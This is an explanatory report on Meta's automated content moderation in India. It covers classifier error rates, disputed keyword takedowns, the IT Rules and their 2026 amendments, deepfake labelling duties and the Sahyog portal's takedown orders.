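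The higher threshold saves 4,410 legitimate posts but leaves up 600 more violations. Most people would accept that trade for rude slogans about a separatist movement, but few would for child sexual abuse material, so a company needs different thresholds for different rules.

It can also use both thresholds at once. Software removes the 1,690 posts above the higher threshold, and reviewers check the 5,010 posts between the two. About seven in eight of these are legitimate. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would find the 600 extra violations and leave the other posts up. The demand for human review makes most sense for these posts, because the software classifies them less reliably and a reviewer can settle many of them in a few seconds.

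The general formula uses three quantities. Let *b* be the share of posts that break the rules, *C* the share of violations that the classifier catches and *F* the share of legitimate posts that it wrongly flags. The share of removals that are wrong is then

*F*(1 − *b*) / [*F*(1 − *b*) + *Cb*]

With *b* = 0.02, *C* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.05, this gives 0.049 / 0.067, so 73% of removals would be wrong. If half of the posts broke the rules, the same classifier would be wrong in only 5% of its removals, because there would be fewer innocent posts to remove by mistake. This is why a classifier that works well on a test set full of violations can do badly on a live platform, where most people who mention Khalistan are discussing the news.

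Meta's main published accuracy figure is a share of all posts, including holiday photos that no filter would ever flag. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts made on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. If the 100,000 posts in the example came from a platform with 10 million posts, the classifier's 4,900 wrongful removals would be about 0.05% of the total. The platform's owner could truthfully report an error rate below 0.1% even though almost three in four removals were wrong.

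Nothing suggests that Meta's real removals are that bad, but the published figure can't rule it out. The figure is consistent with up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. It is also a worldwide average, so a week of many mistaken removals over one word in one country would barely change it. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled false positives for a "very brief period" at the end of 2025, and the overall rate of mistakes otherwise stayed about the same.

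### What the Indian cases can prove

The best evidence that a single word can be banned comes from Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site. According to Alt News (2026), Instagram repeatedly removed one of the site's posts that mentioned "Burhan Wani" and restricted a fact-check for using the word "Khalistani". A separate Alt News report on the first case is headlined "Alt News post survives only after 'Burhan Wani' is removed".

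That is close to an experiment, because if only the name changed between the versions, the name caused the removals. But this is only one post, and the result doesn't show whether the name was on a list or pushed a classifier's score over a threshold. The "Khalistani" case is weaker evidence because Alt News doesn't report a version of the fact-check without the word.

More accounts and more posts would make the test stronger. The Markup ran tests of that kind on Instagram with 82 new accounts and 14 existing ones. Nongraphic photos of the Israel–Hamas war were 8.5 times more likely than other posts to be hidden from the page of a hashtag The Markup had made up. Nobody seems to have run such tests with Indian names.

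Alt News also found that Instagram searches for "Burhan Wani" and "Monu Manesar" returned nothing. Manesar is a Hindu cow-protection vigilante whom police have linked to the killing of two Muslim men. Both men have been in the news for years, so the empty results suggest that someone blocked their names. A fault could also be the cause, since The Markup saw Instagram return "no results" to some users for its own harmless hashtag, which had more than 100 posts, but a fault is unlikely to have affected two such notorious names by chance. Even if Instagram blocks searches for these names, it may not use the same list to remove posts.

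The hashtag #ResignModi is the clearest case of Facebook acting on a string of characters. On 28 April 2021, during a deadly wave of Covid-19, Facebook hid posts in India that contained the hashtag and showed users a notice that some of the content broke its Community Standards. *Facebook hid posts calling for the resignation of Indian Prime Minister Modi* (Abril, 2021) quotes the company as saying it blocked the hashtag "by mistake, not because the Indian government asked us to". Four days earlier, the government had asked Facebook and Twitter to take down posts critical of its handling of the pandemic, so many people probably doubted this explanation.

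The case shows that Facebook could hide every post with a given hashtag, whatever the posts said, but not that anyone had listed the phrase in advance. The Markup created the hashtag #safemarkup, posted uncontroversial pictures under it and reported 11 of the posts as spam. Nearly two weeks later, Instagram hid the hashtag for some hours for supposedly breaking its guidelines. The delay makes the cause uncertain, but a burst of user reports could plausibly get a hashtag hidden even if no employee had ever seen it. Modi's supporters could have reported #ResignModi in large numbers.

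Other cases are hard to explain with a simple word list. The Wire compiled 21 of its posts that platforms had withheld in India by early August. Several concerned Nijjar's killing or the alleged plot against Pannun, which fits a list of separatist names, but others concerned a film trailer, a speech in parliament and a claim that Chinese troops had encroached on Indian territory. Instagram withheld the post about the troops, but Facebook left its version up. A word list that Meta used on both platforms would normally have caught both posts, so an order against one link is a better explanation.

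Some mistakes don't seem to involve words at all. In July the journalist Raghav Trivedi posted a video about a man who attacked protesters on their way home. Instagram removed it with a notice that it "may show children being abused", according to Newslaundry's *As cops target ‘offensive’ posts, Jantar Mantar reportage and reels are disappearing* (2026). A classifier that mistook the street attack for child abuse would explain this better than any list of names. The notice also indicates that, unlike in most of the July cases, the video was removed under Meta's own rules.

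### Is Rahul Gandhi's name a keyword?

The biggest current claim about a banned name is in the Youth Congress petition to the Delhi High Court. The party's youth wing alleges that Meta uses the name and photographs of Rahul Gandhi, who leads the opposition in the lower house, as keywords to block posts (Jha, 2026, *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*). The blocked posts include a birthday greeting between party workers, a wedding invitation and a tribute to Gandhi's father. The Youth Congress argues that these posts have only Gandhi's name or photo in common (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi's automated takedown law*).

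These removals are hard to defend, but they are weak evidence that a keyword triggered them. Gandhi is the party's most prominent leader, so his name or face will appear in much of what its youth wing posts. Posts that Meta blocked for some other reason would look much the same. The petition would need to show that Meta blocks posts with Gandhi's name more often than similar posts without it.

The timing doesn't fit a fixed list very well either. Sinha reports that Meta restricted some of the posts on the day they went up and others months later, and that it put some back. A filter with Gandhi's name on its list from the start would have caught each post when it went up.

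Meta attributes the rise in its Indian restrictions to software that finds "100% identical copies" of unlawful material. A wedding invitation is unlikely to be such a copy. But if the software compares individual photos, a standard portrait of Gandhi in a restricted post could match the same portrait in a greeting card. That would be media matching, as may have happened with Modi's video. To the party, it would look like a ban on Gandhi's face. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain restrictions on posts that contain only the name.

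Meta opposed the petition on 3 December. Its lawyer, Arvind Datar, treated the challenge to the takedown law as a matter for the central government, according to *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC* (Biswas, 2026).

### A Meta word list or a government order?

Alt News asked Meta whether it keeps a list of forbidden words or whether the government had ordered the blocks. Meta had not replied when the site published its report. Outsiders have no reliable way to find out, because a post removed for a forbidden word can look the same as one removed on an Indian agency's order.

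The notices can indicate a legal restriction, but the usual Indian wording, which was also in the notice Shatarup Ghosh received, does not identify an authority. Alt News' *Government orders trigger sweeping Instagram censorship days after CJP protest* found this wording on two videos by the news outlet Maktoob Media, one of which disappeared within minutes of upload. Maktoob's editor would have seen the same message whether an agency had ordered the removal of that video or software had matched it to something an agency had already ordered removed.

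Meta tells users in most countries which authority asked for a restriction. In *Content restrictions*, the company lists India as one of seven exceptions, citing mainly "legal obligations and regulatory considerations". Iyer (2026) notes in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* that the notices Alt News examined also offered no way to appeal.

On its India page for the second half of 2025, Meta reports restricting more than 9,000 items at the direction of two ministries and the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre. It gives broad categories for some of them, such as defamation and hate speech, but no reasons for individual posts.

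The government has also disclosed little. Surya (2026) reports in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* that Newslaundry used India's freedom of information law to ask about notices sent through Sahyog, the Home Ministry's takedown portal, and got no answer. Newslaundry also sent questions to Delhi Police, and only one police station responded.

In May, Meta blocked a reel of Rahul Gandhi with Tamil Nadu's chief minister, C. Joseph Vijay, citing the IT Rules, and restored it after widespread criticism. The ministry then said it had nothing to do with the block and blamed an internal error at Meta, according to Alt News. If that is true, Meta's notice cited a legal requirement that didn't apply to the reel. But the ministry's denial alone doesn't settle whether the government or Meta was responsible. The High Court, which next hears the Youth Congress case on 18 January, could order both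 sides to disclose who was responsible for blocking the posts in the petition.

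## Does Indian law require human review, and can the government enforce it?

Indian law requires people to oversee some of the automated tools that large platforms use, but it doesn't require a person to approve a takedown in advance, and it doesn't clearly give the ministry the power to demand that. The government's main way to pressure Meta is to threaten to take away its safe harbour. This is a poor way to secure human review, because losing safe harbour would make Meta liable for its users' posts and give it a reason to remove more of them.

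### Which automated tools need human oversight?

The duties are in *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*, or IT Rules (Government of India, 2021). Rule 4 applies to "significant social media intermediaries", which are social media platforms whose registered users in India exceed a threshold set by the government. Facebook and Instagram are far above that threshold.

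Rule 4(4) requires these platforms to use technology to look for depictions of rape or child sexual abuse, and for anything "exactly identical in content" to a post they have already taken down because of a court order or a government notice. Platforms used to have to "endeavour" to do this, but an amendment in force since 20 February 2026 dropped that word. The Indian law firm Khaitan & Co, in *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), interprets the change as a shift from best efforts to strict compliance.

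As safeguards, the same rule requires a platform's measures to be proportionate, taking free speech and users' privacy into account. The platform must arrange "appropriate human oversight" of these measures, including a periodic review of any automated tools. The review has to consider how accurate and fair the tools are, whether they tend towards bias or discrimination, and how they affect privacy and security. The rule does not specify how often the review should happen, who should do it or whether anyone outside the company can read it.

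These requirements apply to the tools, not to individual decisions. A platform could plausibly comply by having staff test a sample of its software's matches twice a year, even if nobody reviewed any posts before the software removed them. Apar Gupta, founder of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, reads the rules the same way. "Nothing mandates human review of each automated decision," he said in NDTV's *Meta's Indian Dilemma*. He thinks the government can require some human oversight under the existing rules, "but only partially".

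The safeguards also cover only the "measures deployed under this sub-rule". These include software that finds copies of posts under a legal restriction, but not a keyword filter that enforces Meta's own policy on dangerous organisations. The law therefore doesn't require human oversight of the kind of system that officials complained about most. If copy-finding software hid Modi's video, the law already required people to oversee that software. The ministry had a better legal argument about the video than about the "pro-Khalistan" announcement.

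Rule 4(4) covers only content "exactly identical" to material already taken down. If the restricted copy was a parody with new captions burned into the picture, the original was not identical to it, and software that matched the two went further than the rule requires. If someone had reposted the video unedited and an agency had ordered that copy down, the original was arguably identical. The rule has no exception for the person who first posted the material, including the Prime Minister.

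The rule requires platforms to use technology to search for child sexual abuse material, and they can hide a match without waiting for a person to confirm it. The August request left open whether they had to wait.

### What must Meta tell a user whose post it removes?

Rule 4(8) covers content that a large platform removes "on its own accord" under rule 3(1)(b), which lists what users must not post. The list includes obscene material, impersonation, content harmful to children and anything that threatens India's unity, security or public order. Before such a removal, the platform must notify the user and give its reasons. It must also offer "an adequate and reasonable opportunity" to dispute the removal and ask for the post back. Its Resident Grievance Officer, an employee who lives in India, must oversee how the company handles these disputes.

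The rule requires notice before removal but doesn't say how long before, so software can send the notice and delete the post a second later, leaving the user no time to object. A person has to be involved only after the user complains, and even then the officer has to oversee the process, not decide each case.

The rule may also not cover some keyword removals. Meta's policies forbid things that the Indian list doesn't mention, and a company could argue that a removal based only on its own rules is not a removal "under" rule 3(1)(b). A user has a stronger argument from the text when Meta's policy overlaps with the list, as it does for terrorism. If Meta removed a post for praising a banned armed group, the user could reply that the list covers such praise as a threat to national security, so the rule applies even if Meta was wrong about the post.

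Rule 4(8) doesn't apply when an agency or court has ordered Meta to remove a post, because Meta is then carrying out somebody else's decision. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a copy that Meta's software finds by itself. No authority has named that copy, so removing it looks like Meta's own action, but Meta removes it because of an earlier order.

| | Policy removal over a word | Legal restriction of a post named in an order | Legal restriction of a copy found by software |
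|---|---|---|---|
| Must people oversee the tool? (rule 4(4)) | No | No | Yes |
| Must Meta give notice and reasons first? (rule 4(8)) | Yes, if the ground is on the list in rule 3(1)(b) | No | Unclear |
| Must a person at Meta decide before the takedown? | No | No | No |
| Can the user complain to the grievance officer? | Yes | Yes, but the officer can't cancel the order | Yes, and the officer could correct a wrong match |

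### One removed post, step by step

The "pro-Khalistan" announcement shows how this works, on the assumption that Meta removed it under its own rules and that rule 4(8) applies.

1. Facebook tells the government department that it is removing the post, and why. A sentence naming the policy on dangerous organisations would probably be enough. Facebook doesn't have to reveal which word caused the removal or whether a person saw the post.
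2. The department disputes the removal through Facebook's own process. Meta "may" decide within a reasonable time, and the rule sets no number of days.
3. The department can also complain to the grievance officer, who must acknowledge the complaint within 24 hours and resolve it within seven days. Meta has to issue a ticket number so that the department can follow the complaint, and has to give reasons for its answer "to the extent reasonable".
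4. If the officer refuses or misses the deadline, the department has 30 days to appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee. The central government appoints the committee's chairperson and two other members, and two of the three must be independent. The whole appeal takes place online. The committee tries to decide within 30 days, and Meta must obey its order.

A department that appealed on the day it lost could wait 37 days in total, or longer if the committee missed its target, and by then few people would want to read about the extradition.

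The February amendment's deadlines for acting on takedown requests are all about half as long as the old ones or shorter, according to MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers on the amendment.

| What the user asks for | Deadline until February 2026 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of nudity, impersonation or a morphed image | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Removal of most other content on the list in rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
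| Restoration of the user's own post, as a general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Some of this difference is reasonable, because an intimate image left up for a week does more damage than the removal of most posts for that long. But a news report or a call to protest loses its value within days, and the rules put complaints about the removal of such posts in the slowest category.

A user who wins an appeal gets back only the post they complained about. The grievance officer and the committee decide individual complaints, so a successful appeal doesn't take the word off the list or change the classifier's threshold, and the same software may remove the department's next announcement. A review of the software could correct these settings, but the review in rule 4(4) doesn't cover filters that enforce Meta's own policies.

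Many users never get to appeal a legal restriction, since the notices that Alt News examined named no authority and offered no way to appeal. A user who doesn't know who made the decision can hardly explain why it was wrong. The committee is also poorly placed to judge these cases, since the government appoints its members and another part of the government may have ordered the takedown. For a publisher in a hurry, the practical remedy is to delete the name and post again, as Alt News found.

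Rule 3(1)(n) more broadly requires intermediaries to respect citizens' constitutional rights, including free speech. A user could rely on it in court, but it sets no procedure or deadline.

### Do the AI labelling rules push platforms towards automation?

The February amendment is mostly about deepfakes, and it runs counter to the request for human review. It applies to "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual material made or altered by computer so that it seems authentic and could be mistaken for a real person or event. The definition excludes text and routine edits such as cropping, subtitles and noise reduction.

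Under rule 4(1A), before a user's post goes up, a large platform must ask the user whether the content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and add a prominent label if the content turns out to be synthetic. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, lists these among the new obligations. The ministry gives the example of a "Yes/No" question at upload, after which the platform checks the answer against the file's metadata and other signals.

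The rule's wording, "automated tools or other suitable mechanisms", would legally allow a platform to use people for the checking. But people can't watch every Instagram video before it appears, so the first check has to be automatic, and people can only look at the doubtful cases. Khaitan & Co expect platforms to keep upgrading their tools as users find ways around them, and to rely on automation and real-time monitoring to meet the shorter deadlines.

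A wrong label does less harm than a wrong removal, because viewers can still watch the video. Deepfake labels on genuine videos, which worried the officials, are therefore a smaller problem than the "pro-Khalistan" removal, though still embarrassing for a politician. The officials proposed sparing prominent verified accounts from automatic labels, but this has no basis in rule 4(1A) as the ministry explains it, because the duty to verify and label applies to every uploader. Meta could have a person confirm each label on a minister's page, but it couldn't skip the check.

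Beyond labels, Rule 3(3) requires services that let users create or share synthetic media to take reasonable technical measures to stop certain kinds altogether. These include sexual abuse material, forged documents, videos of people saying things they never said, and fabricated recordings of events such as riots or election violence. The last two are hard for software to detect. To tell whether a video of a riot is fabricated, a system may need information about whether the riot happened, which it won't have in the first hour after a real one.

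*From draft to notification* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, argues that false positives are inevitable at this scale and that platforms may respond by suppressing borderline posts in advance, without notice or appeal. The incentives in the rules support this prediction. According to MeitY's answers, a platform doesn't risk its safe harbour by removing content with automated tools. Freshfields, an international law firm, reads the amendment the same way for platforms that act on violations they discover themselves. But a platform that "knowingly" permits, promotes or fails to act on unlawful synthetic content has failed in its due diligence and may lose safe harbour.

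Meta can lose its section 79 immunity for missing a deepfake, but the section doesn't penalise it for deleting a news video. This gives Meta good reason to set a low threshold for removal and accept more mistakes. The word "knowingly" limits this effect, because a platform that checked properly and was fooled has a defence. The Week's article, however, says that platforms face consequences whenever their tools fail. Until a court decides how much a platform has to know, cautious company lawyers will probably plan for the harsher reading.

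The ministry's October 2025 draft of the amendment would have required labels covering 10% of the picture. The final version requires only labels that people can easily notice.

### What can an oral request oblige Meta to do?

India's August request has very little legal force by itself. An agency can compel Meta to take down a particular unlawful post by sending it a notice under section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, but a request about how Meta runs its moderation is not such a notice. To make human review a general duty, the government would need to find a basis for it in the existing rules or amend them.

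Rule 4(9) lets the ministry call for any additional information from a large platform that the ministry considers necessary for this part of the rules. It could ask for Meta's periodic reviews of its matching software, with error rates for each Indian language, or for the log of what happened to Modi's video. Rule 4(1)(d) already requires platforms to report each month how many items they removed through automated monitoring. The reviews would help show how many of those removals were mistakes, which the monthly figure doesn't.

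Officials told NDTV that they were also considering independent audits of algorithms. Gupta replied that nothing empowers the ministry to demand source code or the weights that determine a post's ranking. He argues that section 87 of the IT Act lets the government write due diligence rules but doesn't clearly give it a general power to audit. Rule 4(9) weakens his argument a little, because it lets the ministry request "additional information", which is a broad phrase. But a power to request documents is much narrower than a power to send in auditors, and the words "for the purposes of this part" limit requests to those connected to a duty already in the rules.

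The ministry often works through advisories, written statements of what it expects. In March 2024 it issued one on AI models, then replaced it two weeks later after the industry objected. On 29 December 2025 it told platforms to review their compliance immediately and reminded them that their immunity depends on due diligence, according to NE Herald's *Centre warns social media platforms of legal action over obscene, unlawful content*. Critics regard such advisories as non-binding and sometimes broader than the law allows, according to a commentary on the legal analysis website Mondaq.

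Ignoring an advisory is still risky for Meta. If a user later sues the company over a post, a lawyer can produce the advisory as evidence that Meta knew what due diligence required. Rule 4(1)(a) also requires each large platform to employ a Chief Compliance Officer in India, who can be held personally liable if the company fails in its due diligence. The rule entitles the company to a hearing before it is held liable, but doesn't mention one for the officer. An officer facing that risk is likely to take even an informal request seriously.

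### Would the spring 2026 draft make advisories binding?

MeitY's *Draft amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* (2026), published on 30 March, would add rule 3(4), requiring intermediaries to comply with the ministry's clarifications, advisories, directions, codes of practice and guidelines. Compliance would become part of the due diligence on which safe harbour depends. Intermediaries would have to comply with an advisory only if it is in writing, names its legal basis, specifies who must do what, and is consistent with the IT Act and the rules.

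The August request would fail the first of these conditions. A written version could meet them, at least in part. The draft covers advisories on the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of existing duties, and "appropriate human oversight" in rule 4(4) is vague enough that a ministry might interpret it. The ministry could say that oversight is appropriate only if a person confirms each match before the platform hides a post. Meta would then have to comply or challenge the advisory in court.

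The ministry would find it harder to use an advisory to require human review of keyword removals. Rule 4(4) doesn't cover them, and rule 4(8) requires notice and a chance to dispute the removal, but not a human decision. An advisory that added that requirement would look more like a new rule than an interpretation of the existing ones. If the government's study of single-word takedowns leads it to act, amending the rules would be safer.

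The changes would attach a serious penalty to ignoring documents that platforms can now treat as advice. That is hard to reconcile with MeitY's description of them as "clarificatory and procedural" and its expectation that they will improve legal certainty. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the government to withdraw the draft because companies would have to follow a range of executive instructions to keep their immunity. It expects the risk of losing immunity, together with shorter deadlines, to make companies censor legitimate posts. The Mondaq commentary objects that advisories would gain the force of law without the scrutiny that rules receive.

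These are good objections, but the draft's power could also help users. The same clause would let the ministry demand faster removal or require a person to read a post before a platform removes it. However, the ministry alone would choose between the two, without asking Parliament, and could change its mind at any time.

The ministry moved the deadline for comments from 14 April to 29 April and then to 7 May. On 21 April, it issued a new version that would also require a label to stay visible throughout a synthetic video. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) still listed the proposal as a draft on 1 July. On 22 August, a day after Business Standard reported the request for human review, an official said the ministry might bring the rule on advisories into force separately from the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*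 (2026). The ministry apparently didn't want to wait for the more contested parts, such as extending government oversight to ordinary users who post about the news.

### Is a platform that recommends posts still an intermediary?

In August, government sources told IANS that a platform may not qualify as an intermediary if it determines "what is shown to whom" and promotes content for payment (*Govt asks Meta to curb deepfakes and harmful AI-generated content*, 2026). They argued that choosing what users see amounts to publishing, and that publishers are responsible for what they publish. A company that loses the legal protection given to intermediaries can face action over its users' posts under any law, including India's criminal code.

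The argument relies on section 79(2)(b) of the IT Act, which denies immunity to a platform that selects the receiver of a transmission. Legislators probably had something like a telephone exchange in mind, where the sender dials the number. But on Instagram, a user in Chennai may see a video from a stranger in Delhi only because Meta's software picked it for her.

Gupta replies that "selecting" means a directed, human choice, whereas a recommendation system applies the same criteria to millions of posts. He warns that the government's reading would also strip immunity from search engines, spam filters, app stores and streaming recommendations. He also points out that Indian law has no category of "publisher" for platforms. The Act defines an intermediary by what it does, and a company that fails the conditions in section 79 is still an intermediary, but with ordinary liability. He thinks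 ministers who call platforms publishers are bargaining.

His last point is the strongest, and the IT Rules support it. Rule 4(3) covers large platforms that take money to make content more prominent or to target its recipients. It requires them to label that content as advertising, but still calls them intermediaries. That makes it hard for the government to argue that paid promotion stops a company from being an intermediary. Rule 4(3) doesn't prove that these companies keep their immunity, though, because a rule can't override the Act.

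His warning about spam filters is less convincing. A court could distinguish between a search engine, which responds to a request, and a feed that offers people videos they never asked for. Jyoti Panday, an independent researcher on technology policy, suggests a narrower test of this kind, in which platforms could lose immunity when their algorithms actively curate and amplify illegal content. She cites a case against TikTok in which a US appeals court treated the app's recommendations as the company's own expression, so American immunity for other people's content didn't cover them. She notes that American law differs from India's, so an Indian judge could draw on the case but wouldn't have to follow it.

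Officials conceded to NDTV that the courts would have to decide. A parliamentary panel has found that no platform had ever lost safe harbour, which makes the threat less credible. The threat may still work, because Meta can't know how a judge would read section 79 and would rather avoid a court test in a country with so many of its users.

The threat to remove Meta's safe harbour is poorly suited to securing human review, however. Without safe harbour, each defamatory or inflammatory post that Meta left up would be a legal risk, and the easiest way to reduce that risk would be to remove more posts on weaker evidence. Meta would still face no penalty for mistakenly removing a police announcement. The duties on human oversight, notice and appeal in rules 3 and 4 also apply to intermediaries, so if the government fully won its claim that Meta is not one, Meta would no longer be bound by the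 rules closest to what officials asked for.

### What happened after the August talks?

As the talks went on, officials gave more detail about the human intervention they wanted. By 11 August, according to NDTV, they wanted at least two people to review content involving prominent personalities before any automated action. They also insisted that the review be more than a formality after the software had already decided. They wanted reviewers who knew Indian languages and politics well enough to recognise satire. For everyone else's posts, officials seem to have asked for "stronger human checks" without saying how many reviewers they wanted.

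Ministry officials said Meta had committed to greater due diligence in dealing with unlawful content, a promise about posts that should come down. They said Meta had only partly complied on deepfakes and was giving priority to prominent people. Together with the extra review Meta promised in July for prominent accounts, this suggests that the company accepted the narrow version of the request and avoided the wide one.

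The government continued to press Meta over safe harbour. On 17 September, Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reported that the government was now questioning Meta's status because of the advertisements on its platforms. In October Meta announced new AI systems for reviewing advertisements. It also said it had removed 5.3 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in India in the first half of 2026, and had found more than 98% of them before anyone complained, according to IANS's *Govt asks Meta to review Facebook and Instagram recommendation systems* (2026). Meta was therefore using more AI to address officials' other complaints, two months after they had asked it to rely on AI less, although rule 4(4) requires the use of automated tools against child sexual exploitation content.

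The ministry next wrote to Meta about recommendations. In an advisory dated 10 October, it asked Meta to ensure that its systems don't cause "disproportionate exposure of users to a single or limited set of narratives". Free Press Journal's *Centre Asks Meta To Review Instagram, Facebook Algorithms To Curb Misleading Content* (2026), a PTI story, quotes the document. The ministry asked Meta to review how it ranks content, so that it doesn't keep recommending misleading or manipulated posts, and to add context to pictures of current events when the date or place is unclear. It also asked Meta to more quickly identify, review and escalate posts that are spreading widely and could cause confusion, violence or public disorder. IANS reports that the ministry wanted all this done immediately, with an account of the measures taken.

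In August, officials denied wanting Meta to overhaul its algorithms, Telangana Today reported. A review is less than an overhaul, but the October advisory did ask Meta to change what its algorithms show people. Ministry sources told PTI that government agencies had reported that Meta's algorithms appeared to favour one kind of content.

Digital rights advocates raised concerns about censorship and free speech, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks Meta to review content recommendation system* (2026). The timing gives them some support. The advisory names no incident, but it came while the Cockroach Janta Party and opposition parties were protesting in Delhi to demand the Chief Election Commissioner's resignation over a revision of the electoral rolls. A widely watched protest will look like a "limited set of narratives" to a government that dislikes it, and the quoted passages give no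 measure of when exposure becomes disproportionate. IANS lists unverified claims about police action among the posts that need extra context. That category would include most videos of a policeman hitting a protester until someone confirms them.

The October advisory also gives review a different purpose. In August, officials wanted a person to protect legitimate posts from a machine's mistakes. In the advisory, as PTI and IANS describe it, review is meant to catch popular posts that might cause trouble. A reviewer hired to catch those posts could also protect legitimate ones, but only if Meta told them they could leave a post up.

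A later advisory did more for users. On 2 December, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported that MeitY had asked platforms to share government takedown notices with the people affected, including the action taken and the alleged violation. This would help fill the gap that rule 4(8) leaves for legal restrictions, but it doesn't cover blocking orders under section 69A, a separate power in the IT Act. It would be most useful to people whose posts an agency has named. If software has matched someone's post to an earlier one, the only government notice is about the earlier post, and the user would need to see that notice to show that the match was wrong.

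## Why are the government's own takedown orders carried out without human review?

Meta carries out Indian takedown orders automatically because it has only three hours to act, and because refusing an order puts its legal immunity at risk, while hiding a lawful post has almost no consequences for it. No rule stops the company from having someone review each order first. But a reviewer could change little unless Meta was willing to refuse orders, and officials have probably never named most of the posts that Meta now hides in India.

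### From an officer's form to a hidden post

The orders travel through Sahyog, the takedown portal that the Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) built and opened in October 2024. The Wire obtained the manual that government agencies use. Together with reports on Meta's end of the system, it gives this sequence:

1. An authorised officer, for instance in a state police force, opens a form and chooses a platform from a menu. The officer enters one link or uploads a whole list.
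2. The officer picks one or more reasons why the content is unlawful from a set of options. Attaching evidence is optional.
3. Sahyog passes the notice to Meta through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets two computer systems exchange data directly. Meta's software can then hide the post in India without anyone at the company reviewing it. This comes from an Indian Express investigation, which Dureja, in *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, summarises.
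4. Meta's software looks for exact copies of the post, as rule 4(4) requires, and hides those too.
5. The user gets a notice that cites a legal request or an "automated system". Tapping "See why" brings up the same message, and "How we made this decision" adds only that Meta acted on "a local legal requirement", as Alt News found.

The two wordings in the last step may mean different things. When the Cockroach Janta Party's Instagram page temporarily disappeared on 22 July, the notice cited a "legal request". Shatarup Ghosh and Maktoob Media both got the "automated system" notice within minutes of posting. An officer probably didn't have time to find those posts and fill in the form, so software probably matched them to something an agency had already listed. Sonal Hayat, a journalist at The Independent, got the same notice for an Instagram story that reshared someone else's tweet. Popular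 tweets are widely copied, so an agency could already have listed another copy. Meta hasn't explained the difference between the notices, so this is only a guess.

A platform can object to a notice by asking the agency for more information or explaining why it cannot comply, but the officer who sent the notice decides whether its reasons are good enough. If the platform does not respond within 36 hours, it receives a demand for an explanation. Twelve hours later, the officer can upload a First Information Report, the document that opens a police investigation in India. These timings date from before the government shortened the deadline. The manual's list of stakeholders includes ministries, police and platforms, but not the people who wrote the posts.

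A mistaken takedown is also hard to undo. When Meta later agrees that a post was lawful, it asks the government for an unblocking order instead of restoring the post itself, according to a report in The Hindu that The Wire summarises.

### Is a notice the same as an order?

Indian officials can get a post taken down under section 69A or section 79 of the IT Act (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). Most Sahyog notices use section 79(3)(b).

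Section 69A lets the central government block content only on listed grounds, such as national security, public order and preventing incitement to certain crimes. According to Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026), a committee examines each request, the platform or the person responsible for the content gets a chance to reply, and the government records its reasons in writing. India's Supreme Court upheld the section in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), largely because of these safeguards. In practice the safeguards are weaker, because an emergency rule lets the government skip the notice and hearing, and a confidentiality rule keeps the orders secret, often even from the people whose posts were blocked.

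Section 79(3)(b), by contrast, is written as an exception to safe harbour. A platform loses its immunity for a post if the government notifies it that the post is unlawful and it fails to act promptly. Read literally, the section lets the platform choose between removing the post and facing possible liability for it in court, but both the government and Meta treat the notice as an order. An anonymous Meta employee told Newslaundry, whose report The News Minute carried, "We have to comply with the notices", because the company would otherwise lose its immunity.

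| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A power to order blocking | A condition for keeping immunity |
| Who can use it | The central government | Central ministries, state governments and senior police |
| Grounds | A short list | A breach of any law, including defamation |
| Who examines the request first | A committee, except in emergencies | The officer who issues it |

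The third row matters a great deal in practice. On 1 April, police in Goa filed a one-page complaint against an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers. They accused it of posting "objectionable/defaming content" about prominent people, including the state's chief minister, but cited no individual posts. The account is now blocked in India. Section 69A doesn't list defamation as a ground for blocking, and state police cannot issue orders under it.

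### Three hours instead of 36

Until 20 February 2026, platforms had 36 hours to act on a government notice, and they now have three hours. The pressure for a shorter deadline came partly from a parliamentary committee on women's welfare, according to ThePrint's *No platform’s ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026). Its members argued in July 2025 that a morphed or intimate image can go viral within hours and do irreparable harm.

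That is a good argument for intimate images, but the amendment gave those a separate two-hour deadline. The three-hour deadline applies to every other notice, whether it concerns a fake investment scheme or a joke about the ethanol in Indian petrol. If an officer sends a notice at 1 am, the platform must comply by 4 am, before it could ask an Indian lawyer whether a doubtful post breaks the law. Under the earlier 36-hour deadline, it could have asked in the morning.

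The three-hour deadline makes legal advice impractical, but it leaves enough time for a person to open a link and look at it. The deadline alone doesn't explain why Meta carries out these orders without human review.

### Why does Meta obey when X argues?

Meta obeyed at least one order even before the change, when it had more time. In December 2025, Delhi Police told it to take down two AI-generated videos that the Congress party had posted, showing Modi with the industrialist Gautam Adani. Meta found that the videos did not violate its Community Standards, but hid them in India anyway. In a disclosure to Lumen, a Harvard database of takedown notices, the company explained that refusing would risk its safe harbour and expose its local staff to criminal penalties, Scroll.in reports.

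An analysis in the NALSAR Tech Law Forum calls this a Hobson's choice, because a platform loses its immunity if it disobeys and may suppress lawful speech if it obeys. Meta would bear the consequences of wrongly refusing an order, whereas a wrongful removal harms the user. A company that has decided to obey nearly every order would probably see paying someone to read them as a waste of money.

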